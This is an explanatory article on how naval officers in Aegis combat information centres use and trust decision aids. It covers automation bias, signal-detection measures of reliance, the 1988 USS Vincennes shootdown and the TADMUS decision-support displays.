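# How naval commanders understand and trust automated recommendations: displays, explanations and automation bias

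## Who decides in a warship's combat information centre, and how reliance on automation is measured

The combat information centre is the compartment of a warship where the crew gathers sensor data and directs the ship's weapons. In Britain it is called the operations room. Officers there track aircraft, ships and missiles on screens, judge which are dangerous and decide what to do, usually within minutes but sometimes within seconds. Computers have helped since the early 1960s, at first mainly by keeping the information on the screens up to date. Later software also took over some of the judgement, and in a few tightly defined cases it can launch missiles. Navies are now adding aids that use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples.

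A decision aid is software that gives an assessment or recommends an action, which a person may accept or reject. An officer may kill civilians by following wrong advice or lose the ship by ignoring right advice. The US Navy had a disaster of each general kind within fourteen months. In May 1987 the frigate USS *Stark* failed to recognise an Iraqi air attack and was hit by two missiles. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, with 290 people aboard. According to Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), these two cases made decision support a priority for the fleet. Psychologists and engineers have since run many experiments on displays, explanations and confidence information (an aid's own estimate of how likely its advice is to be right). Most participants were students doing simplified naval tasks, so findings reported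 for "operators" often describe undergraduates.

### One aircraft, from first detection to the order to fire

Suppose an aircraft takes off from an airfield used by both airliners and fighters, 60 nautical miles from an American cruiser, and heads towards the ship at 450 knots. It will be overhead in eight minutes. The cruiser runs air defence for a group of ships around an aircraft carrier, using Aegis, the American combat system that links a ship's main radar, computers and missiles. Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, describe the eleven-person team that does this job. They interviewed five experienced specialists and then built a computer model of the team.

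The radar systems controller sees the aircraft first. The combat system opens a track, a running record of one detected object, with its position, course, speed, height and assigned identity. An electronic warfare operator checks whether the aircraft is emitting radar signals and, if so, what kind of aircraft carries that radar. The tactical information coordinator manages the data links, over which other ships and aircraft share what they have detected.

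The identification supervisor then challenges the aircraft by identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio question-and-answer system that aircraft use to identify themselves to radars. IFF readings can be misleading. Shortly after the airliner took off, the *Vincennes* picked up a military IFF reading that most likely came from an F-14 fighter, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Two anti-air warfare coordinators, one for the ship and one for the group, manage the sorting of tracks into friendly, neutral, unknown, suspect and hostile. Officers with, typically, more than ten years' experience of the E-2 Hawkeye radar aircraft can still qualify for the group post, Naval Aviation News (2025) reports.

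The coordinators report to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship in combat from the combat information centre on the captain's authority. A cruiser in charge of a group's air defence has two of these officers, one for the ship and one for the force, and the force officer decides disputed identifications and the release of weapons. The captain can always intervene, but the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an undated course for junior officers, specifies that the captain designates tactical action officers in writing and usually gives them authority to release weapons. When one of them orders an engagement, the missile systems supervisor fires.

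Liebhaber and Feher studied how officers judge whether a track is dangerous. Their participants had on average three and a half years at sea in Aegis air-defence jobs. They knew 18 kinds of evidence and typically used between 6 and 13. Six weighed most: the aircraft's origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to a commercial air lane, and radar emissions. Participants began with a guess about the type of aircraft and compared the evidence with what such an aircraft ought to do. When a fact did not fit, Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that anyone gave up the guess. Participants interpreted the fact to fit it, and in about 36 per cent of such cases they supplied an explanation. If officers hold on to a label from software as firmly as they hold on to their own, an aid that proposes an identity in the first minute will affect how they interpret later evidence.

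In Calfee and Rowe's model of the same step, a simulated officer adds up points for a track's course, speed, height, radar signal, origin and IFF mode, then compares the total with thresholds that depend on the general threat level. The officer classifies a track with 460 points as neutral at threat level white, suspect at yellow and hostile at red.

The team has little time for all this. In one of the settings that Calfee and Rowe list, it radios a query to an unknown aircraft at 30 nautical miles and a warning at 20. The aircraft in the example covers the distance between them in 80 seconds. It takes another 96 seconds to come within eight nautical miles, the range at which the *Vincennes*'s missiles hit the airliner, and the order must come earlier because a missile takes time to reach its target. For each decision, Calfee and Rowe's experts proposed upper limits of 10 seconds for an aggressive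 officer, 20 for a balanced one and 30 for a cautious one. These limits are settings for a model, not measurements. Time was also short in the real case. *The Fog of War* puts the take-off of Iran Air Flight 655 at 0947, and *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* puts its destruction at about 1054 on a clock that appears to run an hour ahead, so the flight lasted about seven minutes.

The staff also has other questions to answer in those minutes. Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025), three US Navy officers, imagine a carrier group that may have only minutes to respond to an attack, while its watch officers must also work out whether a satellite link is down because of a fault, interference or jamming.

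A ship's crew has even less time to respond to a missile. Anti-ship missiles fly low, so the horizon hides them until they are close, as Hyer, Johnston and Roe note in *Combat System Effectiveness Modeling to Support the Development of Anti-Air Warfare Tactics* (1995). A missile that appears at 15 nautical miles and flies at 600 knots arrives in 90 seconds. For this case Aegis has a setting called Auto-Special, in which the ship automatically fires at a contact once it meets conditions that people have specified beforehand.

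The table marks where software already acts in this sequence and what a newer AI aid would contribute.

| Step | Who does it | What software already does | What an AI aid would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar systems controller, electronic warfare operator | Detects and tracks aircraft, shares tracks between ships | An alert to a track that behaves oddly |
| Identify | Identification supervisor, anti-air warfare coordinators | Records IFF replies, applies preset identification rules | A proposed identity, perhaps with a confidence figure |
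| Evaluate the threat | Coordinators, tactical action officer | Calculates course, speed and closest point of approach | A ranking of threats, with reasons |
| Decide | Tactical action officer or captain | Calculates the time to intercept | A recommended course of action |
| Fire | Missile systems supervisor | Launches by itself under Auto-Special | Nothing, so long as it remains an aid |

Work on the right-hand column is under way. One example is Daniel H. Wagner Associates' *Artificial Intelligence Software-Based Autonomous Battle-space Monitoring Agent*, which the US Navy sponsors and intends for Aegis ships. Earlier, Liebhaber and Feher turned the officers' habits into a rule-based program, and its threat ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people. That is respectable agreement, but it isn't evidence that the program or the people were right, because Liebhaber and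 Feher built the program from officers' judgements and then compared it with officers' judgements.

### Four stages of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers consider how far a system automates each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft chapter on military command systems by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, combines these stages with an older ten-step scale, which runs from a person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to anyone. Two arrangements in the middle of the scale matter most for weapons. Under management by consent, the machine waits for a person to approve its choice, while under management by exception, it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it in time. Researchers use "degree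 of automation" to mean how much of a task a machine does, measured along both the stages and the scale.

The degree of automation on an Aegis cruiser varies by task. The system gathers most of the information and does much of the analysis, but people make nearly all the decisions. Action is either manual or, under Auto-Special, fully automatic. Officers still exercise judgement under Auto-Special, but they do so when they write its conditions and switch it on, perhaps hours before any missile appears.

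When automation only recommends an action, the officer still makes the final decision, but limited time and earlier filtering can weaken that control. Operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile, in its automatic mode, had about 15 seconds to reject an engagement, which Cummings and colleagues judge too short to sort out a false target or check an identity by other means. Earlier stages can also settle the matter before a recommendation exists, for example by leaving a track off the officer's screen. A commentator in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap", in which software selects which options reach the commander, who never gets to judge the ones it filters out.

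Automating the early stages also affects situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what will happen next. Cummings and colleagues warn that too much automation can cause people to lose this awareness, let their skills fade and struggle to take over when the machine fails. Too little automation has other dangers, chiefly overload. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain observed overload in an experiment on people who supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness both fell significantly when one person supervised 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12, even though nobody steered the missiles by hand.

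Operators' awareness is hard to measure. One common method freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks the operator what was where. Cummings and colleagues report concerns that the interruptions may disturb the task and that people who expect questions may behave differently. Asking people to rate their own awareness avoids the interruption, but the ratings reflect how people judge themselves more than how aware they are. Researchers also dispute how closely awareness and performance are related. An interface may improve awareness scores without changing decisions, so researchers interested in decisions have to measure them directly.

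### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

The same caution applies to trust. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does with the advice, which trust influences but does not determine. A tactical action officer may distrust an aid and follow it anyway because there are 20 seconds left and no other source. Another may trust the same aid but overrule it because the rules of engagement require a visual identification first. Using a questionnaire to measure whether operators trust the system will miss both cases.

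Lee and See argue that the aim should be calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the aid is in the situation at hand. More trust is therefore not always better. An aid may be excellent over open ocean but poor near a coast with heavy civil air traffic, and an officer with calibrated trust would rely on it over the ocean and check it near the coast.

Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already named the two ways in which reliance goes wrong in a 1997 article on how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. They also used "abuse" for the practice of designers and managers who automate a task without thinking about the people left to run it. Two related terms recur in the later literature. Automation bias is over-reliance on a decision aid, either by acting on its wrong advice (commission)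 or by missing what it failed to flag (omission). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an algorithm's advice even though it is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. Most of the experiments behind these terms come from outside the armed forces. When Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment*, they noted how little behavioural research on military settings existed.

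Designers usually try to correct misuse and disuse through the interface. They add confidence figures or transparency, which means displaying an aid's goals, reasons and expected outcomes alongside its recommendation. One influential model divides transparency into three levels. To test whether such an addition works, an experimenter has to distinguish operators who recognise bad advice from those who are suspicious of all advice.

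### Telling discernment from suspicion

Researchers can measure reliance on automation with signal detection theory. Psychologists and engineers developed the theory in the 1950s for observers deciding whether a faint signal was present, and it also applies to a person deciding whether a recommendation is right.

In an invented example, an aid makes 100 recommendations, 75 correct and 25 wrong, and two operators judge them all. Operator A accepts 69 of the correct ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones. Operator B accepts 60 of the correct ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts.

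| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions out of 100 | 79 | 75 |
| Hit rate (H) | 69/75 = 0.92 | 60/75 = 0.80 |
| Correct rejection rate | 10/25 = 0.40 | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| False alarm rate (F) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.83 | −0.29 |

A has the better total and yet lets 15 wrong recommendations through, against B's 10. The last two rows explain how both can be true. The theory assumes that every recommendation leaves the operator with an impression of how right it looks. Correct ones look better on average, but the impressions scatter around their averages in two bell curves of equal width, and the curves overlap. The operator sets a cut-off somewhere and accepts whatever falls above it. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias is the position of the cut-off relative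 to the midpoint between the peaks, and a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.92) is about 1.41, because 92 per cent of the curve lies below that point. For operator A, d′ = 1.405 − 0.253 = 1.15 and c = −½ × (1.405 + 0.253) = −0.83. For operator B, d′ = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.09 and c = −½ × (0.842 − 0.253) = −0.29.

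So the two operators are about equally good at telling good advice from bad, with A very slightly ahead. B catches more errors because B rejects more advice of every kind, including good advice. If a new display led operators who used to behave like A to behave like B, its designer could truthfully report that it cut the number of accepted errors by a third. But the display would have made operators warier without making them better at judging advice, and a written warning might have had the same effect. The shifting thresholds in Calfee and Rowe's simulation work the same way. At threat level red, the simulated team classes more tracks as hostile because it requires less evidence, and its ability to distinguish an airliner from a fighter need not have changed.

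Whether B's caution helps depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A wrongly rejects 6 recommendations and wrongly accepts 15, while B wrongly rejects 15 and wrongly accepts 10. If the two mistakes are equally serious, A does better, with 21 mistakes to B's 25. B does better once accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 1.8 times as serious as rejecting a right one. A tendency to accept is therefore not a fault in itself. If the aid is right three times in four and the mistakes are equally serious, the best cut-off for someone with A's sensitivity is about −0.95, slightly more accepting than A's own. In a combat information centre, the two mistakes are seldom equally serious, and which is worse depends on the recommendation. Wrongly accepting "hostile" may lead the crew to shoot down an airliner, and wrongly accepting "neutral" may let a missile through.

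Overall accuracy hides these differences, especially as the aid improves. An aid that was wrong a quarter of the time would be unlikely to pass its trials, and much of what a ship meets is routine traffic that is easy to classify, so wrong advice is rare in service. Accuracy is the hit rate times the share of correct advice, plus the correct rejection rate times the share of wrong advice. When 95 recommendations in 100 are correct, A scores 89.4 per cent and B scores 79. Someone who accepts every recommendation without looking scores 95, higher than either. Even in the original example, that person ties with B at 75. If a better interface raised A's correct rejection rate from 0.40 to 0.60 and left the hit rate unchanged, A would accept a third fewer wrong recommendations, but overall accuracy would rise by only one percentage point.

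Rare errors also make experiments difficult. If five of the 100 recommendations in a session were wrong, A would catch about two and B about three, and a difference of one catch is too small to support a finding. Experimenters therefore test many people, or they make the aid fail far more often than a navy would tolerate. Frequent failures provide enough data, but they also teach participants within the hour that the aid is unreliable, whereas a watch officer who has seen it give the right answer every day for months has learned that it is reliable.

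## USS Vincennes, 1988: what the displays showed and what the crew believed

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. Seven minutes later two of the cruiser's missiles hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. His findings, with comments by two superiors, make up the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), better known as the Fogarty report.

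Fogarty could compare people's memories with the Aegis tapes, which recorded what the radar measured, which IFF replies the system attached to each track and which buttons most of the console operators pressed. The two differed so much that he sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. One serious gap in the tapes was that analysts could not recover what the captain, the tactical action officer and the coordinator of the group's air defence had called up on their own consoles.

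### The seven minutes

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Ships also had standing instructions to label "all" tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, objects to these instructions in a less heavily censored copy of the US Department of Defense report. An operator gave the airliner that label as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable at his console, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

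The table sets the tapes beside what the crew did. Times are Greenwich Mean Time, and distances are nautical miles from the cruiser.

| Time | On the tapes | In the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 miles, IFF Mode III code 6760 | Operator labels the track "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Several operators have the track on their consoles |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | Supervisor announces a military IFF code and "possible F-14"; one of the ship's two guns jams |
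| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 0652 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire at 20 miles |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude |
| 0654 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch; 8 miles, 13,500 feet when hit | Rogers turns the firing key |

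Some of the crew had the right figures. The operators who warned the aircraft by radio gave its altitude as 4,000 feet at 0649, 7,000 at 0651, and 9,000 and then 10,000 at 0652, a steady climb that agrees with the tapes. By 0652 they were also addressing the aircraft as an "Iranian F-14".

The timing of the descent reports comes from testimony. The tactical information coordinator, who was passing ranges and altitudes over the internal voice circuit, testified that he reported falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first of these reports and the decision to fire. Crist thought Rogers heard about a rapid descent at some point in the final minute and 40 seconds. Three other people supported the coordinator's account, though Crowe could not tell whether they had done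 so independently.

Afterwards the ship reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. The tapes showed it climbing through almost 13,000 feet at about 385 knots. Fogarty traced one operator's memory of 7,800 feet to the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when it was falling into the sea. Crowe at first gave the public a similar wrong account, describing a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

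### Altitude, IFF codes and track numbers

Rogers and his senior officers saw much of the tactical situation on four large screens, each 42 inches square. These showed tracks as symbols on a flat map, with a line for course and speed and a label of up to 24 characters. They could not show altitude in real time. To find it, someone had to select, or "hook", the track and read a small text display on a console, which listed the track number, identity, position, course, speed, altitude, IFF replies, tracking quality, bearing and range.

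That list did not show rate of climb. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude, remember it and read it again, while the range a few entries away was falling fast. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have misread his console and swapped the two, or might have called out ranges without saying what they were, so that listeners took them for altitudes. "Fifteen, fourteen, thirteen" can mean miles or thousands of feet. Crist blamed the group coordinator, who sat beside Rogers, because a quick look at his own console would have shown him an increasing altitude. That is a little unfair, since one look would have shown him only the current altitude, but a reading above 11,000 feet should have made him doubt that the aircraft was diving.

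The large screens also misled the crew in smaller ways. The screen in front of the group coordinator showed the civil airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. Rogers was suspicious because the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre, and the airliners he had seen kept to the middle. At 0650 an operator typed "F-14" into the track's label, and from then on the crew's guess appeared on the same screen as the radar's measurements.

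The guess that the airliner was an F-14 came mainly from an IFF reading. Military aircraft use Mode II, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. Aegis attached each IFF reply to a track, and it only ever recorded Mode III code 6760 for the airliner. The identification supervisor also had a separate box, the remote control indicator, which displayed replies from a chosen band of distances called the range gate. Selecting, or "hooking", a track did not make the gate follow it, so the operator had to move the gate by hand. The supervisor hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. In that time the aircraft flew six or seven miles, but the gate stayed near the airfield. The box then displayed Mode II code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor attributed it to the airliner.

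Fogarty established that the crew had wrongly attributed the Mode II code to the Airbus, which had no Mode II equipment. He did not establish where the code came from, but he thought the likely source was a military aircraft on the ground, because a layer of air near the sea was carrying radio signals unusually far that day. He named a C-130 transport, an F-4 and an F-14 as candidates. The Naval History and Heritage Command's later statement that the source was most likely an F-14 is therefore more specific than his evidence supports. The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 may not have begun with the IFF reading. Two people recalled hearing of F-14s at 0647, and Crist refers to an early identification by the ship's signals intelligence compartment, which denied making one.

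The track numbers have caused the most speculation. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner over the data link as track 4474, and several operators hooked it under that number. The number later changed to 4131; the tactical information coordinator recalled that the airliner was still more than 30 miles away at the time. By 0652 the number 4474 was assigned to a different aircraft, 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The tapes show that one operator called up this track for five seconds, and the system dropped it 40 seconds later.

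Later writers conjectured that someone who still knew the airliner by its old number had read the other aircraft's details by mistake. The speed fits this explanation, since the ship afterwards reported 445 knots for an airliner flying at about 385, but the altitude does not fit, because 11,900 feet is close to the airliner's own altitude and far from 7,800. A single five-second look also cannot explain why several people believed over the next two minutes that the airliner was descending. Fogarty ruled out a crossover on the data link, in which two aircraft carry the same number at once. An operator could still have typed the outdated number, but nobody can settle this without the senior officers' console records.

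### Expectation, interface or disbelief

Fogarty relied heavily on the medical team's explanation, scenario fulfilment, in which someone who is sure what is happening may unconsciously reject or distort facts that do not fit. On this account, the tactical information coordinator became convinced that he was watching an F-14 attack and then reported the descent he expected, although his own console showed a climb. He used every gap on the voice circuit to repeat his warnings, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The ship's air-defence coordinator was inexperienced and had not completed his qualification, so the others treated the louder tactical information coordinator as a leader. Meanwhile, the cruiser was turning hard at 30 knots to keep its working gun on the boats, and books and loose equipment were falling off the desks.

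The explanation agrees with Liebhaber and Feher's later finding that some officers interpret awkward facts to fit their first guess. But it is a diagnosis made after the event. The medical team arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and the tapes could not record what the crew perceived. If the coordinator simply swapped two numbers, expectation may explain only why nobody corrected him.

Others would put more weight on the interface. Every important error in the case involved an awkward feature of it: the large screens left out altitude, the gate did not move with the aircraft, and the track number changed. The call of "possible" airliner at 0651 supports both views. The officer who made it had noticed the altitude slowly rising, so the data were readable. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the large screen showed nothing that would have backed him up.

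The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, offers a partial comparison. Two of its crew took the aircraft for the regular "Haj flight" to the Gulf states, though their tactical action officer did not remember being told. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and partly because of precedent. But the *Sides* had different displays and a calmer combat information centre, and the aircraft was not heading for it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the interface from that of expectation. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* interpreted them as blaming the operators. Fogarty did conclude that Aegis had "functioned as designed", but the design also included how readable the system was under fire.

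In their 2026 article on the West Point cadet experiment, Kahn and colleagues offer a third reading, that the case was one of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected that output. They cite the 2024 report on automation bias, in which Kahn and colleagues made nearly the same claim.

The record does not support the claim that Aegis identified the Airbus as an F-14. The crew saw two identities on 3 July, "unknown-assumed enemy" and "F-14", and operators had entered both. The 2024 report's own table gives friend, unknown and hostile as examples of Aegis identities, which either a user or a preset rule assigns. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a matter for human judgement. The radar operators could not tell how big a contact was.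 Aegis correctly showed a steady climb inside an airway and a Mode III code, which suited an airliner. But this did not prove that the contact was one, because any aircraft can send Mode III, and Iranian military aircraft had used every mode and sometimes followed civil routes. The frigate and the cruiser also failed to pick up the Airbus's weather radar, which might have pointed to a civil aircraft.

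So the crew had no correct advice to reject. A weaker version of the claim holds, because the group coordinator preferred people to data. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. He failed to consult the machine, and trusting a console more does not help much if nobody looks at it. The crew also accepted one machine reading too readily, the Mode II code on the supervisor's box. That error is closer to automation bias, although the box made no recommendation and a person assigned its code to the wrong aircraft.

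How much the errors mattered is harder to judge. Fogarty believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack, and that without the F-14 label Rogers would still have faced an "assumed hostile" contact that did not answer warnings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Crowe's defence is strong if the "assumed hostile" label is accepted, but it takes that label for granted. Every track out of Iran was treated as an enemy by default, and the displays gave the captain little evidence that could identify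 one as an airliner.

### What the inquiries recommended

Fogarty asked the Navy to reconsider the large screens so they could show altitude, and to find a way to make the IFF gate follow the hooked track. Crowe wanted the screens to indicate whether a contact was "ascending" or "descending". After visiting an Aegis mock-up, he added that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, with the vital data on the large screen, so that he and his assistants would not have to keep shifting their attention between displays.

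On training, Fogarty wanted a fleet-wide scheme for identifying aircraft in crowded skies, and exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners, with the proper IFF codes, close to simulated enemies. He also asked for a review of how the Navy taught Aegis IFF operators. He recommended that the *Vincennes* strengthen the post of ship's air-defence coordinator and relieve the group coordinator of radio-talker duties. Crowe thought one of the two coordinators should confirm any important report, such as a falling altitude, that arrived just as the captain was about to fire.

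Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist nevertheless sent the group coordinator a non-punitive letter of censure for passing on information he had not checked, but the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crist also said he would correct the guidance that treated every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

Both Fogarty and Crist called for research on stress in ships like the *Vincennes*. The Office of Naval Research began TADMUS, its programme on tactical decisions under stress, as a result of this shootdown and the attack on the *Stark*, according to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*.

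## The TADMUS decision support system, 1990 to 1998

Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) had two branches. One developed training for combat teams, and the other, at a Navy laboratory in San Diego, developed a display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. Before designing the display, the San Diego group put officers into a mock combat information centre and recorded their mistakes.

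### Errors in the simulator

The laboratory had six linked consoles that imitated those of an Aegis cruiser. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reported on ten pilot sessions, each with a team working through three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. In the scenarios, friendly countries had reasons to change sides, several nations flew the same Western aircraft, and unidentified aircraft approached without answering warnings. The aircraft flew away at the end, as they often do at sea, so there was no correct outcome to score. Instead, an expert observer recorded errors during the scenarios, 148 in total.

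The most common error was losing the tactical picture, which happened 33 times, though 18 of these cases came from a single scenario. In 21 cases nobody acted on a message, and in 15 the team was slow to notice or respond to an important contact. Teams issued warnings late ten times and too early twice. In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant one they had already declared hostile.

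Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) then reported a fuller baseline study in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*. Its participants were twelve serving officers in six pairs, each made up of a captain and a tactical action officer. Naval personnel working for the experimenters filled the other four consoles, because weak support teams had made experienced officers perform worse in the pilot sessions. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention and many more that did not. Analysts transcribed everything the teams said and counted "tactically significant" errors, meaning those that might cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment.

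The officers made 14 errors on average, with a range from 9 to 22. The breakdown of the errors only makes sense if these figures are for one pair in one scenario, which is roughly one error every two minutes. The officers carried out about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Most of the errors were omissions. The officers had not issued the warnings, or had not prepared the ship's defences by the time an aircraft was close enough to launch a weapon.

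Wrong actions were less common, and most of them were warnings, for example to an aircraft still inside its own country's airspace. In 24 runs the officers wrongly engaged two aircraft, both Mirage F-1 fighters. The analysts counted these engagements as errors because the officers had skipped identification or warnings, not necessarily because the aircraft were harmless. The baseline study therefore contained a great many failures to act, like that of the *Stark*, but hardly any attacks on harmless aircraft, like that of the *Vincennes*.

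The transcripts also contained memory errors. Officers recalled track 7003 as 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or attributed one track's actions to another (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996, *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*). Some kept their first assessment of a track throughout the scenario, whatever they learned later. Hutchins and colleagues blamed limits of memory and attention. That was an inference from transcripts, but it gave the designers a clear aim, which was to display on screen as much as possible of what officers had been keeping in their heads.

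### Recognising a pattern and building a story

The designers also wanted to know how officers reach decisions when things go well. Hutchins and colleagues drew on an analysis of 14 real incidents that identified 183 decisions by senior officers in Aegis cruisers. Of these, 103 were about what was happening and 80 about what to do. Officers reached about 87 per cent of their assessments by matching the features of the situation to something they already knew and the other 13 per cent by constructing a story. They chose an action by recognising a suitable one in 95 per cent of cases and by comparing several options in the other 5 per cent.

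The psychologist Gary Klein calls the first strategy recognition-primed decision making. Suppose that a jet leaves a fighter base, drops to a few hundred feet and heads for the ship with its targeting radar on. A tactical action officer who has trained against missile attacks recognises the pattern. From memory of similar cases, the officer knows the pilot's likely goal, the signs to watch for, what should happen next and a response that has worked before. The officer considers responses one at a time instead of listing and scoring them. If there is time, the officer imagines carrying out the first response, adjusts it if it has a flaw, and turns to the next most typical one if it would fail.

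Explanation-based reasoning, the second strategy, comes from research on jurors by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. They found that jurors arrange the evidence into a story about who did what and why, then choose the verdict that fits the story best. Officers do something similar when facts are missing or seem to contradict each other. *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995) shows an example in an early design for one of the display's windows. An aircraft away from the civil air routes is descending and accelerating. It does not answer warnings, and it is not using a fire-control radar, which guides weapons. One story is that it is attacking, which requires assuming that its fire-control radar has broken down. Another is that it is in distress, which requires assuming that its IFF, radio and navigation equipment have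 all failed. Both stories account for the facts, so the officer has to decide which assumptions are easier to believe.

The San Diego group's central hypothesis was that a display would reduce errors if it presented information the way experienced officers already think. One objection is that a common strategy can still be inaccurate. The *Vincennes*'s crew were matching a pattern too, and a display that speeds up recognition will also speed up mistaken recognition unless it makes obvious which evidence doesn't fit the pattern. The designers responded by supporting two strategies on one screen. The top half was for quick decisions on whether to shoot, and the bottom half held most of the evidence for more deliberate ones.

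### What each module showed

The first prototype ran on a personal computer beside the officers' usual Aegis displays. In 1996, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison described its six modules in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*.

The track summary showed the same figures as a standard console, but aligned them and put a clear label beside each, which should make them harder to confuse. Officers who tried it said it was much easier to read. The module also showed the program's assessment of whether the track was a threat.

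The track history module plotted an aircraft's path by height and range, so officers could see whether it was climbing or descending instead of comparing remembered altitudes, as the *Vincennes*'s crew had to. It also marked the distances at which the aircraft could hit the ship and the ship could hit the aircraft, which officers otherwise had to remember or ask for.

The response manager, directly below, was meant to prevent omissions. Each planned action, such as a warning or the launch of decoys, had a bar on a distance scale. The bar ran from the earliest to the latest point at which the action would be effective, and a moving pointer showed the aircraft's position. The track history used the same scale, so an officer could compare what the aircraft was doing with what the ship should be doing in response. The designers planned to use colour to mark the actions the crew had already taken.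 According to Morrison and colleagues, however, the version that officers tested gave no information about completed actions or about a track's response to warnings, which were among the things officers in the baseline study had forgotten.

The track priority list ranked up to ten contacts that the program rated most urgent and showed the next action due and the latest alert for each. The designers hoped it would stop officers from overlooking a contact or fixating on a single one.

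The "comparison to normal values" module helped officers match patterns by using coloured squares to show whether each of eight characteristics of a track fitted the typical values for a threat and for a non-threat. Moving the cursor over the square for radar emissions brought up the details, such as a Cyrano IV radar, which is carried by the F-1 fighter and so suggests an Exocet anti-ship missile. Officers liked getting these details without asking the electronic warfare operator. But they did not much like the module or use it as the designers had intended, and the second prototype left it out. This fits poorly with the theory, because the designers had built this module most directly for the strategy behind 87 per cent of assessments. Experienced officers may simply want the facts quickly enough to match patterns themselves.

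### Evidence for and against a threat

The sixth module, "basis for assessment", supported explanation-based reasoning. The officer chose one of three hypotheses about the selected track (potential threat, non-threat or unknown) and saw lists of the evidence for the hypothesis, the evidence against it and the assumptions needed to accept it.

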